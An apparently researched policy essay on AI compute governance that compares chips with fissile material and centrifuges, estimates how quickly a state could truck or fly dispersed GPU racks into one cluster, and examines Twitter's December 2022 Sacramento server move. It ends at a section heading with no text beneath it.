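# How portable AI chips are compared with fissile material and centrifuge cascades

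## What would have to be moved, and why distance might cause delay

Compute governance means regulating artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing hardware developers need to build it. Chips are physical objects, whereas algorithms, data and finished models are easy to copy and therefore hard to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) bases the case for hardware controls on four properties: outsiders can detect large collections of chips, governments can deny people access to chips, chips' capacity can be measured, and very few companies can make advanced ones.

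An international agreement could use those properties to cap the size of AI training runs. Inspectors would monitor the chips, and the agreement might also restrict where they can be kept. One option is dispersal, spreading the monitored chips over many sites, each too small for a forbidden run. The opposite policy, consolidation, gathers them at a few sites. Under dispersal, a government that decided to break the cap would first have to bring its chips together, which would give other governments more time to respond. The length of the delay would depend on practical matters of cables, trucks and floor space. Writers on AI treaties often compare chips with nuclear technology, and the comparison can be useful here because states have moved both enriched uranium and the machines that enrich it.

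### From chip to cluster

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI training and use. Most are GPUs (graphics processing units). Nvidia's H100 is a common yardstick, and an "H100-equivalent" is the computing capacity of one H100. A server is a computer that holds several accelerators, commonly eight, and a rack is the cabinet that holds servers. In recent systems, the manufacturer sells the rack as one machine. Nvidia's NVL72, for example, links 72 GPUs in a single liquid-cooled cabinet that weighs more than a tonne.

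A cluster is many servers or racks joined by a fast network so that they can train one model. Sastry and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any amount of computing power that works as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. They add that AI clusters still usually occupy large data centers, because communication between distant parts is inefficient.

Frontier training, the training of the most capable models, needs many chips to finish in a practical amount of time. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the European Union's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ of these a second at the numerical precision common in training, and a well-run job might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate,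 one chip would need 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or almost 800 years, to reach the threshold, while 10,000 chips would need 29 days. A run ten times larger would need 100,000 chips to finish in the same time.

The chips also cannot work through their shares independently. In a typical arrangement, each group of chips takes its own slice of the training data and calculates how the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, should change. The groups then exchange and combine their results before any of them begins the next step. A run repeats this cycle a great many times, and chips sit idle while they wait for the network, so developers put the machines in one building and spend heavily on the links between them.

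Keeping chips at separate supervised sites is meant to prevent them from quickly becoming one training cluster. This would fail if the sites could train a frontier model together over ordinary long-distance lines, and Ansari considers the assumption that they cannot increasingly fragile. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (weights) across continents, and the participants in one such run, INTELLECT-1, synchronized their work only once every 38 minutes. Ten billion parameters is small by frontier standards, and the researchers Ansari relies on think it is unclear whether the method can keep up. If it can, a government could break the cap without moving any racks, and dispersal would cause no delay. What follows assumes that the government still has to move them.

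The usual measure of such delays is breakout time, the time between deciding to break an agreement and having the forbidden capability. In the nuclear case, Sastry and colleagues define it as the minimum time in which a state could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, apply the term to AI, where it means the time an actor would need to carry out a particular prohibited activity. They focus mostly on secret activities, such as covert chip production and hidden data centers. A state that openly seizes chips already on its territory presents a simpler problem, since other governments would know almost immediately.

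Breakout time in that open case has two main parts, reassembly and the training run. Reassembly means removing the dispersed chips, carrying them to one site, and installing and testing them as a working cluster. Dispersal can lengthen only this part. If the training run takes a month, a week of reassembly makes breakout time about a quarter longer, whereas six months of reassembly would account for most of it. The length of reassembly matters because of the response window, the time other parties have to act after they detect a breach and before it gives a decisive advantage. It also matters because dispersal may have a drawback. Barnett and Scher ask whether an agreement might need to gather chips at a few locations to make smuggling and illicit use harder. Dispersing chips would do the opposite, so it has to add enough delay to justify that.

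### Fissile material, centrifuges and cascades

Fissile material can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The two kinds that matter most for weapons are plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU). Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. About 0.7 percent of it is the fissile isotope uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programs, counts uranium as highly enriched once that share reaches 20 percent by weight.

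The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material at which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. This is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235 for HEU and 8 kilograms for plutonium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, argues that these figures are not the minimum for a bomb, although people often read them that way, and points out that the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms for plutonium. All of these amounts are small. Uranium metal enriched to 90 percent that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235 weighs about 28 kilograms and fills roughly a liter and a half, though safe transport would require bulkier containers.

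A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that spins uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed. The heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, move toward the wall, and the lighter ones collect nearer the center. As the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in *Uranium Enrichment*, the slightly enriched stream feeds the next higher stage, and the slightly depleted stream returns to the next lower one.

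One pass through a centrifuge enriches uranium very little, so operators pipe many machines together into a cascade of stages, each of which enriches it a little further. The machines within a stage work in parallel on identical feed, and their number determines how much gas the stage can handle. The stages run in series, and the number of stages determines how enriched the product is. A plant usually holds thousands of centrifuges, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Enrichment Cascades*. The federation's *Gas Centrifuge Technology* notes that cascades for reactor fuel and for weapons connect their machines differently, though the machines themselves can be the same. A cascade's capability depends largely on how its machines are arranged, as does a training cluster's.

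### Is a chip more like uranium or more like a centrifuge?

Sastry and colleagues compare chips to both uranium and centrifuges. In their main account, miners and mills turn ore into yellowcake, a uranium concentrate, and enrichment turns the yellowcake into low- or high-grade uranium. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, which are used to train a model of lower or higher capability. Chips correspond to uranium in this account, but Sastry and colleagues correct the comparison in a footnote. Chips do the processing, and data is the material being processed, so an individual chip is comparable to a centrifuge and a data center to an enrichment plant.

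The footnote's point seems to me too precise for some purposes and crucial for others. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They argue that both require intricate manufacturing, and that the amount of computing power affects what an AI system can do much as the quantity of fissile material affects a weapon's yield. They want to use licenses, inventories and on-site checks to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. For that kind of tracking, it hardly matters whether the item is a material or a machine.

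All these writers accept that the comparison fails at some point, usually over radiation. Baker (2023) observes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive. Centrifuge plants that make weapons-grade uranium also release telltale particles, and Baker finds no obvious counterpart in AI. Ansari, whose paper classifies 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI, likewise notes that chips emit no radiation for border monitors to detect. This difference is important for smuggling but has little bearing on a government that loads its racks onto trucks in full view of the inspectors.

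For open breakout, what counts is portability, and on this the two likenesses lead to quite different expectations.

Baker writes that acquiring weapon-usable material is the hardest step toward a bomb, and that design and assembly are relatively simple. Uranium stays enriched when it is moved, so weapon-usable metal carried across a country is ready for the next process on arrival. The IAEA estimates how long that process takes, which it calls the conversion time: 7 to 10 days to turn HEU metal into finished weapon components, 1 to 3 weeks from a pure compound such as HEU oxide, and 3 to 12 months from uranium enriched to below 20 percent. These times don't depend on where the material came from, so a longer journey adds only the extra travel time.

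A centrifuge cannot enrich uranium while it is disconnected from its piping, and a disconnected AI accelerator cannot train a model. After a move, someone has to install each machine, connect it to the others and get the whole system working again. Dispersing chips would cause a delay of only the driving time if they travel like uranium, but if they travel like centrifuges, the delay would also include reinstallation, which could take much longer than the drive.

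Even if AI chips are more like centrifuges than fissile material, they may not be as hard to move. A centrifuge has a rotor that spins at very high speed and tolerates little misalignment. A rack of chips has no such part, was delivered to its current site by truck, and has connectors designed for quick fitting. Reinstalling a cluster might well be easier than reinstalling a cascade, but the difference can only be measured from actual relocations.

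A trained model resembles enriched uranium in that it stores finished work, but it is far easier to move. Ansari mentions that the weights of frontier models can reach terabytes, and a terabyte takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Sastry and colleagues see a serious limit to the whole nuclear comparison, since anyone with moderate skill can use published weights without the computing power that went into training them. Spreading out the chips can still delay a training run that a violator has yet to carry out, but it can do nothing about a model that already exists.

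### Five stages of reassembly

Moving a cluster's worth of chips involves five stages:

1. Disconnect: technicians shut the machines down, unplug power and network cables, and drain the coolant from liquid-cooled racks where necessary.
2. Load: crews protect the servers or whole racks against shock, roll them out of the building and secure them in vehicles.
3. Carry: trucks or aircraft take them to the receiving site, the data center where the dispersed chips would come together.
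4. Install: crews unload the machines, set them in position, and connect them to power, cooling and the network.
5. Bring up: engineers switch the machines on, test the links between them, replace whatever broke on the way, and keep at it until the cluster runs a joint training job.

Only the carrying depends on distance. The other four stages would be necessary even if the chips came from across the street, so handling may cause much of the delay that dispersal offers, and distance only a little of it.

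The stages also overlap. Crews can install the first racks while others are still disconnecting the last, so adding up five separate durations would overstate the total. A rough estimate is

T ≈ t + N/r

where N is the number of racks, r is the number per day that the slowest stage can handle, and t is the time one rack takes to pass through all the stages. With plenty of trucks, a longer road increases t by a day or two and leaves r alone. With few trucks it is worse for the violator, because each vehicle makes fewer trips and carrying may become the slowest stage. More crews and more loading docks raise r, up to the point where people get in each other's way. The formula is kindest to bring-up, which does not divide so neatly among racks: some faults appear only when the entire cluster runs together.

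To isolate the effect of distance, we first assume that the receiving site already has electric power, cooling, network switches and trunk cabling (the bundles of fiber that run between rows of racks). At a site without these, construction could take longer than any truck journey, and it would cause the delay wherever the chips came from. The IAEA similarly assumes in its conversion times that all the necessary facilities exist and that the operators have tested their processes. It also excludes the time to transport the diverted material, but for chips that time is part of the delay being estimated.

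The assumption favors the violator, so estimates that rest on it are closer to a minimum than to a forecast. It is still plausible, because a large data center that gave up its racks under a dispersal agreement would keep its power supply, cooling and cabling unless the agreement also required their removal. Keeping that equipment would make it an obvious place to return the racks.

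## A worked example: 100,000 GPUs by truck and by air

Carrying is the easiest of the five stages to estimate, because it depends mostly on weight, speed and the number of vehicles. Suppose a government wants 100,000 recent Nvidia GPUs in one data center and has already prepared the building. It would have to move roughly 2,000 tonnes of machinery.

### What the machines weigh

Nvidia lists the DGX B300, a current eight-GPU server, at 168 kilograms, or about 208 kilograms in its packaging, with a power draw of 14.5 kilowatts.

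The NVL72 rack comes in a GB200 version and a newer GB300 version. Both have 18 compute trays that hold the GPUs, nine switch trays that link them, and shelves that supply power. The *Complete NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Power Plant Deployment Guide*, from the vendor iFactory, gives the GB300 rack's weight as 1.36 tonnes (3,000 pounds). The specification sheet from HPE, which sells the rack, lists about 1.5 tonnes (3,300 pounds) when fully loaded and filled with coolant.

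HPE's figure is better for planning because it comes from a manufacturer that specifies what the weight includes. It is also consistent with the parts list in Lenovo's product guide. Lenovo's trays, management switches and empty cabinet add up to about 880 kilograms, which leaves about 600 kilograms of HPE's figure for the power shelves, cable cartridges, pipes and coolant. Lenovo sells the rack with either six or eight power shelves, so some of the difference between the figures may reflect different configurations.

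Power figures vary less. Nvidia's user guide (2025) gives about 120 kilowatts for a GB200 rack, and Supermicro gives 125 to 135 for its version. HPE rates the GB300 rack at 132 kilowatts, with peaks of about 155.

The newest rack on sale in late 2026 is Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which also has 72 GPUs. Nvidia describes it as in full production and lists CoreWeave, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure among the companies already running it. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack. The weight is less certain. Particle News' *Nvidia Details Vera Rubin AI Rack With 10x Performance Per Watt*, a news aggregator's summary, gives it as "nearly two tons", or about 1.8 tonnes if these are American tons. The dimensions below are from GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*.

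| Machine | GPUs | Weight | Height × width × depth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX B300 server | 8 | 168 kg | 0.44 × 0.48 × 0.90 m | 14.5 kW |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 72 | 1,500 kg | 2.50 × 0.60 × 1.07 m | 132 kW |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 72 | about 1,800 kg (press report) | 2.30 × 0.60 × 1.20 m | 227 kW (cooling capacity) |

AMD is taking the same approach with its Helios rack, which also holds 72 GPUs. The Next Web reports that mass production will begin in the second quarter of 2027.

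The server and the GB300 rack both weigh about 21 kilograms per GPU, although the server's figure excludes the cabinet and switches it needs. It takes 1,389 GB300 racks to hold 100,000 GPUs. Before packing, these racks weigh about 2,080 tonnes by HPE's figure, or 1,890 tonnes by the lighter one. They draw about 183 megawatts.

### Preparing a liquid-cooled rack

A crew has good reason to move each rack whole, because then nobody has to undo or remake its internal connections. When Nvidia (2024) released the GB200 design through the Open Compute Project, it described more than 5,000 copper cables in four cartridges at the back of the rack. The trays plug into these cables, and into the coolant pipes, as they slide in. Pushing all the connectors together exerts 6,000 pounds of force, so Nvidia added over 100 pounds of steel to the frame.

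A crew moving liquid-cooled racks in winter has to drain the coolant or heat the trucks. Lenovo ships its racks without water and filled with pressurized nitrogen, which lets them tolerate temperatures from −40 to 70 °C. The lower limit rises to 5 °C with deionized water inside and 10 °C with the glycol mixture. HPE sells a filling station and a hand pump for filling and draining. For a service visit, Lenovo wants equipment on site including a lift, an air compressor, a pump, two 30-liter tanks and a spill kit. This equipment is ordinary, but every dispersed site would need a set or would have to wait for one.

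Weight is also a problem inside the building. A GB300 rack loads the floor with about 2.3 tonnes per square meter, and every floor, ramp and elevator on the way to the truck must be able to bear that.

The large cooling units can stay behind. In HPE's design, a separate cabinet in the row pumps coolant through up to eight racks, so the receiving site would need 174 of these cabinets for 1,389 racks. Supermicro also offers a smaller unit that sits inside the rack and would travel with it.

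Trays can also travel separately, and Lenovo sells spare ones in individual packaging. If the receiving site had kept its empty racks, complete with cables, pipes and power shelves, the violator would have to bring only the 25,000 compute trays, plus the switch trays if those were missing. An agreement that removed the chips but left the racks in place would make this possible. At 29 kilograms each, the compute trays weigh 725 tonnes, about a third as much as the full racks. Moving them separately would take more labor, because the crew would have to pull, pack and refit 25,000 trays instead of rolling out 1,389 racks.

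### The journey by road

A tractor-trailer within the US gross weight limit of 80,000 pounds can carry roughly 20 tonnes. Packaging adds 24 percent to the weight of a DGX B300, but I allow 10 percent for a rack because it already has a steel frame, which brings each packed rack to 1.65 tonnes. Twelve packed racks weigh 19.8 tonnes, so the truck reaches its weight limit with most of its floor still free. HPE's rack is tall enough to be a tight fit in an ordinary trailer.

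At 12 racks per truck, the government needs 116 truckloads. Eight-GPU servers would take more because their boxes are bulky for their weight. If a trailer holds about 80 boxed servers, stacked two high, 12,500 servers would take 157 truckloads.

The time from the start of loading until the last rack is off its truck is

T = L + d/s + U + (k − 1)(2d/s + L + U)

where L is the time to load a truck, U the time to unload it, d the distance and s the average speed. The number of trips each truck makes is k, which is the number of racks divided by the number of trucks times the racks per truck, rounded up. The first three terms describe a single delivery. The last term adds a drive back, another loading, another drive out and another unloading for every further trip.

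This estimate assumes six hours to load 12 racks, three hours to unload them, and an average speed of 60 kilometers per hour. The removal of Twitter's Sacramento servers in December 2022 offers a partial check on the loading pace of half an hour per rack. The estimate also assumes that the racks are already disconnected and drained. If that work takes the crews a day, it adds only one day to the total, because the stages overlap. Averaging 60 kilometers per hour requires relays of drivers. One person driving ten hours a day at 80 kilometers per hour averages only 33 over the full day, and would need 45 hours for a 1,500-kilometer journey instead of 25.

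| Distance | 116 trucks, one trip each | 58 trucks, two trips each | 29 trucks, four trips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 km | 17 hours | 43 hours | 94 hours |
| 1,500 km | 34 hours | 93 hours | 211 hours |
| 3,000 km | 59 hours | 168 hours | 386 hours |

The number of trucks has a larger effect than the distance. Collecting terms shows why:

T = k(L + U) + (2k − 1)d/s

Doubling the distance from 1,500 to 3,000 kilometers adds 25 hours with the full fleet, in which each truck makes one trip. It adds 175 hours with the small fleet, because each truck makes four trips and covers the distance seven times, four times loaded and three times empty.

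Dispersal over long distances would delay a violator by a week or more only if trucks were scarce, and I doubt they would be. Haulage firms in a large country run many thousands of heavy trucks, which chip inspectors don't control. A government planning a breach could hire 116 trucks in advance without attracting much notice. With enough trucks, each additional day of delay requires another 1,440 kilometers of road, and few countries are large enough to add more than two or three days this way.

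### The queue at the receiving site

The formula includes no waiting time for loading docks, which is unrealistic at the receiving site, where all the trucks converge. Suppose the site has ten docks and each truck occupies one for three hours. Unloading all 116 trucks would then take 12 rounds, or 36 hours. At 1,500 kilometers, the convoy arrives at hour 31 and the last truck is empty at hour 67, about twice the 34 hours in the table. At 3,000 kilometers, the total rises from 59 hours to 92.

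Queuing for docks barely slows a small fleet. Twenty-nine trucks need three rounds at the docks on their first visit, but after that they arrive in staggered groups that don't delay each other. The queue adds six hours to the 211 hours they would otherwise take.

At this pace, ten docks can unload 40 racks an hour, or 960 a day. If unloading is the slowest stage, that is the value of r in the rough formula T ≈ t + N/r. But installing or testing the racks may well be slower, and xAI's 2024 Memphis cluster is a useful example of how long those stages take.

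Dispersal at the sending end helps the violator. If all 1,389 racks stood at one remote site with ten docks, loading 116 trucks at six hours each would take 12 rounds, or 72 hours, and the last truck would be unloaded 1,500 kilometers away at hour 100. If the same racks were spread over 20 sites with two docks each, all equally far from the receiving site, each site would have about 70 racks and need six trucks. The fleet would grow to 120 because some trucks would leave partly empty, but 40 docks would be loading at once, and the last truck would depart after 18 hours. The receiving docks would then be the bottleneck, and they would finish at hour 67.

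So spreading the chips across more sites saves the violator 33 hours in this example. It requires more crews, lifts and pumps at once, and a government short of them would save less time. A treaty drafter who wanted to slow the trucks would still do better with a few distant sites that have few docks than with many sites that each have their own docks.

### How many GPUs the violator needs

A violator may need far fewer than 100,000 GPUs. Lenovo lists 5,000 teraflops for each GB300 GPU at 16-bit precision, but this figure assumes "structural sparsity", a technique that skips some of the arithmetic and doubles the rated speed. Without it, the GPU performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly 2.5 times as many as an H100. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, about 4,000 GPUs would reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. They fit in 56 racks, which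 five trucks can carry. With ten docks, no truck would have to wait, so the trucks could deliver everything over 1,500 kilometers in the basic 34 hours.

Newer chips reduce the load further. Nvidia projects that Vera Rubin racks can train a large model in a month with a quarter as many GPUs as GB200 racks would need. If that holds, 25,000 Rubin GPUs could replace 100,000 GB200 GPUs for such a job, and they would fill 348 racks. At the reported weight, a truck could carry only ten of these racks, so moving them all would take 35 truckloads. Weight per GPU has risen by about a fifth, while the training each GPU can do has risen several times. A delay that depends on hauling capacity would therefore get shorter with each generation unless the agreement also kept newer chips out.

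The receiving site might not have enough power and cooling for all the racks. A hall built to supply and cool GB300 racks at 132 kilowatts each cannot run the same number of racks at 227 kilowatts, so the violator would have to leave some positions empty or upgrade the building first.

### When flying is faster

A Boeing 777 freighter can carry about 100 tonnes, enough for 60 packed GB300 racks, or five truckloads. Moving all 1,389 racks would take 24 flights, or 18 with the larger Boeing 747-8 freighter, assuming it carries 130 tonnes. The racks have to stand on the main deck because the lower holds are only about 1.6 meters high. Even so, the aircraft reaches its weight limit before it runs out of floor space.

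Flying adds several steps. The following times are again assumptions:

- six hours to load trucks at the sending site, and one hour to drive to the airport
- three hours to transfer the racks to aircraft pallets, and three to load the aircraft
- the flight itself, at 800 kilometers per hour
- three hours to unload the aircraft, and three to load trucks again
- one hour to drive to the receiving site, and three to unload there

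Flying requires 23 hours of handling and local driving, compared with nine hours of loading and unloading when trucks go the whole way. If every load has its own vehicle, flying is faster for distances d beyond about 900 kilometers, where 23 + d/800 is less than 9 + d/60.

Few governments could put 24 large freighters in the air at once. With six, each aircraft has to make four flights, and each additional flight adds six hours on the ground plus the round-trip flying time.

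| Fleet | 1,500 km | 3,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 24 aircraft, one flight each | 25 hours | 27 hours |
| 6 aircraft, four flights each | 54 hours | 67 hours |
| 116 trucks, one trip each | 34 hours | 59 hours |
| 29 trucks, four trips each | 211 hours | 386 hours |

Six aircraft are slower than a full fleet of trucks at distances up to about 4,000 kilometers, but much faster than 29 trucks at both distances in the table. Aircraft are therefore useful to a government with plenty of trucks mainly on very long routes or where there is no good road. They are more useful to a government with few trucks.

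The ten docks at the receiving site also limit an airlift. Twenty-four flights deliver 120 truckloads, which take the same 36 hours to unload at the docks. With two aircraft parking stands and three hours to empty each freighter, racks would arrive exactly as fast as the ten docks can accept them. A third stand would not speed up delivery, because more trucks would have to wait for a dock.

Dispersal makes an airlift harder in one respect. A freighter's main deck is about five meters above the ground, so every airport the violator uses needs a special loader as well as a long enough runway. An agreement could place the chips far from such airports, which would force the violator to drive. Driving would take nine hours longer than flying at 1,500 kilometers and 32 hours longer at 3,000, assuming 24 aircraft that each make one flight.

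### One million GPUs

A million GPUs fill 13,889 GB300 racks, which weigh about 20,800 tonnes before packing and draw 1.8 gigawatts. Moving them would take 1,158 truckloads or 232 flights.

If everything grows tenfold, including the docks, the times stay the same. A fleet of 1,158 trucks still takes 34 hours to deliver over a distance of 1,500 kilometers, plus the queue, which 100 docks clear in 36 hours. With only ten docks, unloading takes 348 hours, and the last truck is empty about 16 days after loading began, with the journey taking up one of those days. At this scale a violator would gain more from building docks than from shortening the route, but inspectors or satellites might spot the extra docks before the breach.

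With a fixed number of vehicles, aircraft come out ahead:

| Fleet for one million GPUs | 1,500 km | 3,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 116 trucks, ten trips each | 565 hours (24 days) | 1,040 hours (43 days) |
| 6 aircraft, up to 39 flights each | 395 hours (16 days) | 540 hours (22 days) |

For 100,000 GPUs, the 116 trucks had the advantage because they could carry everything in one trip. When both fleets need more than one trip, the advantage depends on how quickly they can return for the next load. At 1,500 kilometers, six aircraft deliver about 37 racks an hour and 116 trucks deliver about 24. Ten docks can barely handle the racks that six aircraft deliver, so a seventh aircraft would save little time.

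To fly a million GPUs as quickly as 100 docks could receive them, a violator would need 20 stands at the receiving airport, each with its own loader, and a freighter landing every nine minutes for a day and a half. Over 1,500 kilometers, this would take about 65 large freighters, more than most countries' cargo airlines own. Loaders, stands and aircraft would probably all run short before the runway reached capacity, and the violator would have to move much of the load by truck.

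## Twitter's Sacramento servers, December 2022

The hurried removal of Twitter's server racks can test the assumed loading times. At the end of 2022, two months after buying the social network (now X), Elon Musk emptied its data center in Sacramento, California. A makeshift crew took out the first 700 or so racks in three days. Many of the data center's racks went to Portland, Oregon, about 930 kilometers away by road.

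### Nine months, ninety days or two weeks

Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk gives the most detailed account, which Techdirt's *The Batshit Crazy Story Of The Day Elon Musk Decided To Personally Rip Servers...* quotes at length. The Sacramento data center was costing Twitter about $100 million a year. On December 22, Musk asked his infrastructure managers about moving its servers to Portland. One of them said that leaving safely would take at least six to nine months, because Sacramento still had to serve traffic. Musk gave her 90 days. She added that Portland had different rack and power densities, so its rooms would need upgrading first.

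Musk thought the move would be trivial. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Moving? It Takes Long*, he estimated it would take two weeks, one for a moving company to carry the computers and one to reconnect them.

Neither of the manager's reasons concerned transporting the servers. A government breaking an AI agreement could switch off its dispersed chips if it was willing to lose the services they ran, and in the worked example it has already prepared the receiving site. It would therefore have little reason to wait six months.

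### The crew and the trucks

The next evening, on a flight to Austin, Musk's cousin James suggested they move the servers themselves, and Musk told the pilot to turn back to Sacramento. A data center employee said one contractor would have to lift the floor panels and another would have to disconnect the electric cables and seismic rods underneath. Musk pried up a panel with a borrowed pocket knife, crawled under the floor and unplugged a rack.

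On Christmas Eve, Musk called in friends and staff from his other companies. Steve Davis, who ran Musk's tunneling firm, the Boring Company, got someone to find a semi-truck and line up moving vans, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk spent Christmas Eve moving servers at one of X's data centers* (2023). The crew rolled the racks out without crates or padding and tied them down with store-bought straps. James had never loaded a semi before. They had loaded four racks by 3 p.m., when executives at NTT, which owned the building, ordered them to stop.

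An NTT executive warned that some of the floors could not take more than 500 pounds of pressure. Musk replied that a 2,000-pound rack on four wheels puts only 500 pounds on each. Isaacson gives each rack's weight as 2,500 pounds, or 625 pounds per wheel. A 3,300-pound GB300 rack on four wheels would put 825 pounds on each.

NTT wanted to use movers who charged $200 an hour. James found a firm on Yelp that charged a tenth as much, and he promised its workers a dollar for every additional rack they loaded onto a truck. Starting on December 26, the crew moved more than 700 racks in three days. By the end of the week, the crew had used every available truck in Sacramento, Business Insider reports, and Twitter's infrastructure team dealt with the remaining racks in January.

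The move was fast partly because the team skipped steps. Company policy required staff to wipe the servers, which held user data, before moving them. Andrew Sayler, a former director of security engineering, testified that Musk had not allowed enough time to do so, according to CyberScoop's *Former Twitter executives*. James instead padlocked the trucks and sent the combinations to Portland in a spreadsheet. The Justice Department later cited the "hasty transport of unencrypted company servers" in a court filing, which Techdirt's *DOJ To Court* reproduces. A government seizing chips on its own territory would probably also skip the wiping.

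The truck shortage is more surprising. Seven hundred racks at 2,500 pounds each weigh about 790 tonnes, or 40 loads of 20 tonnes, although the moving vans would have carried less than that. Distance explains part of the shortage, because it meant that nearly every load needed its own vehicle. At an average of 60 kilometers an hour, the drive to Portland takes more than 15 hours each way, so a truck that left on the first day could hardly collect a second load before the third day.

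The Sacramento move suggests that the 116 trucks in the worked example would be harder to find than they seemed, at least without notice and in a holiday week. Booking ahead or using the army's trucks would avoid the problem. Spreading the chips across several sites would ease it, since each site could hire trucks from its own district.

### Racks or servers?

Reports disagree about whether the crew moved about 700 individual servers or 700 racks of them. Futurism's *Elon Musk Frantically Moved Twitter Servers Himself, Eventually Realized His Mistake* gives the figure as "more than 700 servers". Business Insider describes the vault as holding about 5,200 computers, while Isaacson counts about 5,200 racks of 30 computers each. The confusion may have begun because the people in Isaacson's account often call a whole rack a "server".

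X's engineers later published totals for the Sacramento exit, which Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, reports as 5,200 racks and 148,000 servers, or about 28 servers per rack. These totals indicate that the 700 units moved in three days were racks, which would have held some 20,000 servers. If the crew had moved only 700 servers, it would have cleared about 25 racks, or eight a day, and at that pace 1,389 racks would have taken more than five months.

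The total is less certain than the weight per rack. Isaacson puts all 5,200 racks in the NTT building, but The Information reported that Twitter also leased a second Sacramento data center, run by Prime Data Centers. X's figure may cover both. At the weight Isaacson gives per rack, 5,200 racks come to about 5,900 tonnes, nearly three times the load in the worked example.

### The Sacramento pace applied to 1,389 racks

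Moving 700 racks in three days works out to 233 a day, about a third of the pace needed to meet Musk's estimate of one week for 5,200 racks. The table applies that pace and two slower ones to the worked example's 1,389 racks. One of the slower paces is calculated in tonnes instead of racks, because a GB300 rack weighs a third more than one of Twitter's. The other is calculated from Christmas Eve, so it includes the slow first day and the holiday.

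| How the pace is counted | Pace | One site | Ten sites in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks, December 26 to 28 | 233 racks a day | 6 days | 14 hours |
| Weight, December 26 to 28 | 265 tonnes a day | 8 days | 19 hours |
| Racks, December 24 to 28 | 140 racks a day | 10 days | 24 hours |

The slowest row may be the best guide to the pace of a long job. If Twitter's staff cleared the other 4,500 racks by the end of January, they averaged at least 145 a day.

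These times cover moving the racks out of the building and onto trucks, but not most of the drive or any of the reconnection. The worked example assumed that ten docks at one site could load 1,389 racks in 72 hours, twice as fast as the best Sacramento pace. Its figure of half an hour per rack still looks reasonable. Loading 233 racks a day at that speed would mean loading about five trucks at a time around the clock, or ten at a time for twelve hours a day, and either is plausible at a large data center.

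The last column assumes that each of the ten sites has a crew and a supply of trucks like Sacramento's. Ten such crews would send off racks faster than ten docks at the receiving site could unload them. Over 1,500 kilometers, the move would still take roughly the 67 hours calculated earlier, just under three days. Moving the racks from a single site at 233 a day would take about seven days, so splitting them among ten sites would save the violator about four days, provided it could find ten crews.

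### What went wrong afterward

Twitter's users noticed nothing at first, but internal systems went down and employees had to come to work on Christmas Eve, according to a New York Times report carried by the Deccan Herald. That evening Twitter briefly lost the system it used to sort reports of illegal and harmful content. Former infrastructure staff told the newspaper that the Sacramento shutdown could reduce the company's computing power by about 30 percent.

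On December 28, Twitter failed for several hours. More than 10,000 people in the United States had trouble using it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Twitter reportedly closes Sacramento data center as part of cost-cutting initiative* (2022). Twitter did not explain the outage. Three people who knew its infrastructure said the Sacramento data center could have helped by providing backup capacity. Isaacson writes that the service remained unstable for two months.

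In March 2023 Musk told Isaacson that "the whole Sacramento shutdown was a mistake". He had heard that the data centers could stand in for one another, but not that Twitter's code contained 70,000 hard-coded references to Sacramento. In April he told the BBC that the shutdown had been "quite catastrophic" and that Twitter had lost "a lot of functionality", as Fortune reported.

These failures could all have happened even if no machine had broken. Data Center Dynamics reported that when news of the planned closure came out, a former employee named Gerard Taylor predicted at least one outage because so many files were hard-coded to use only the Sacramento site. The timing also suggests a software cause, since internal tools failed on Christmas Eve, when the crew had barely begun loading.

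Twitter had already lost the use of its Sacramento servers earlier that year without moving them. On September 5, 2022, extreme heat shut down all of the company's equipment there, according to Axios' *Twitter loses key data center due to extreme heat in California* (2022). Users kept their access then too, but a Twitter vice president warned in a memo that if either of the other two data centers failed, the company might not be able to serve everyone. The insiders believed that something close to this had happened on December 28.

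Later failures are harder to attribute. Isaacson also links the server move to the glitches that spoiled Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign launch on Twitter in May 2023. Fortune (2023) points to the layoffs instead. By then Musk had cut more than 80 percent of the staff, including many engineers who knew the older systems.

James said that the servers "all made it to Portland safely" (quoted in Gruber 2023, by a technology blogger who condemned the operation as reckless). But James was talking about arrival, and a server can arrive intact and still fail to start. A web service can also lose a few hundred of 20,000 servers without its users noticing. The move is therefore weak evidence that uncrated racks can be moved without damage, and it provides no breakage rate.

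A government that pulled accelerators out of working data centers would cause the same kind of disruption to whatever ran on them, but it might well accept that. The hard-coded references were a problem for Twitter because it needed its old service to keep running, whereas a violator wants the machines for a new purpose.

### How far AI racks resemble Twitter's

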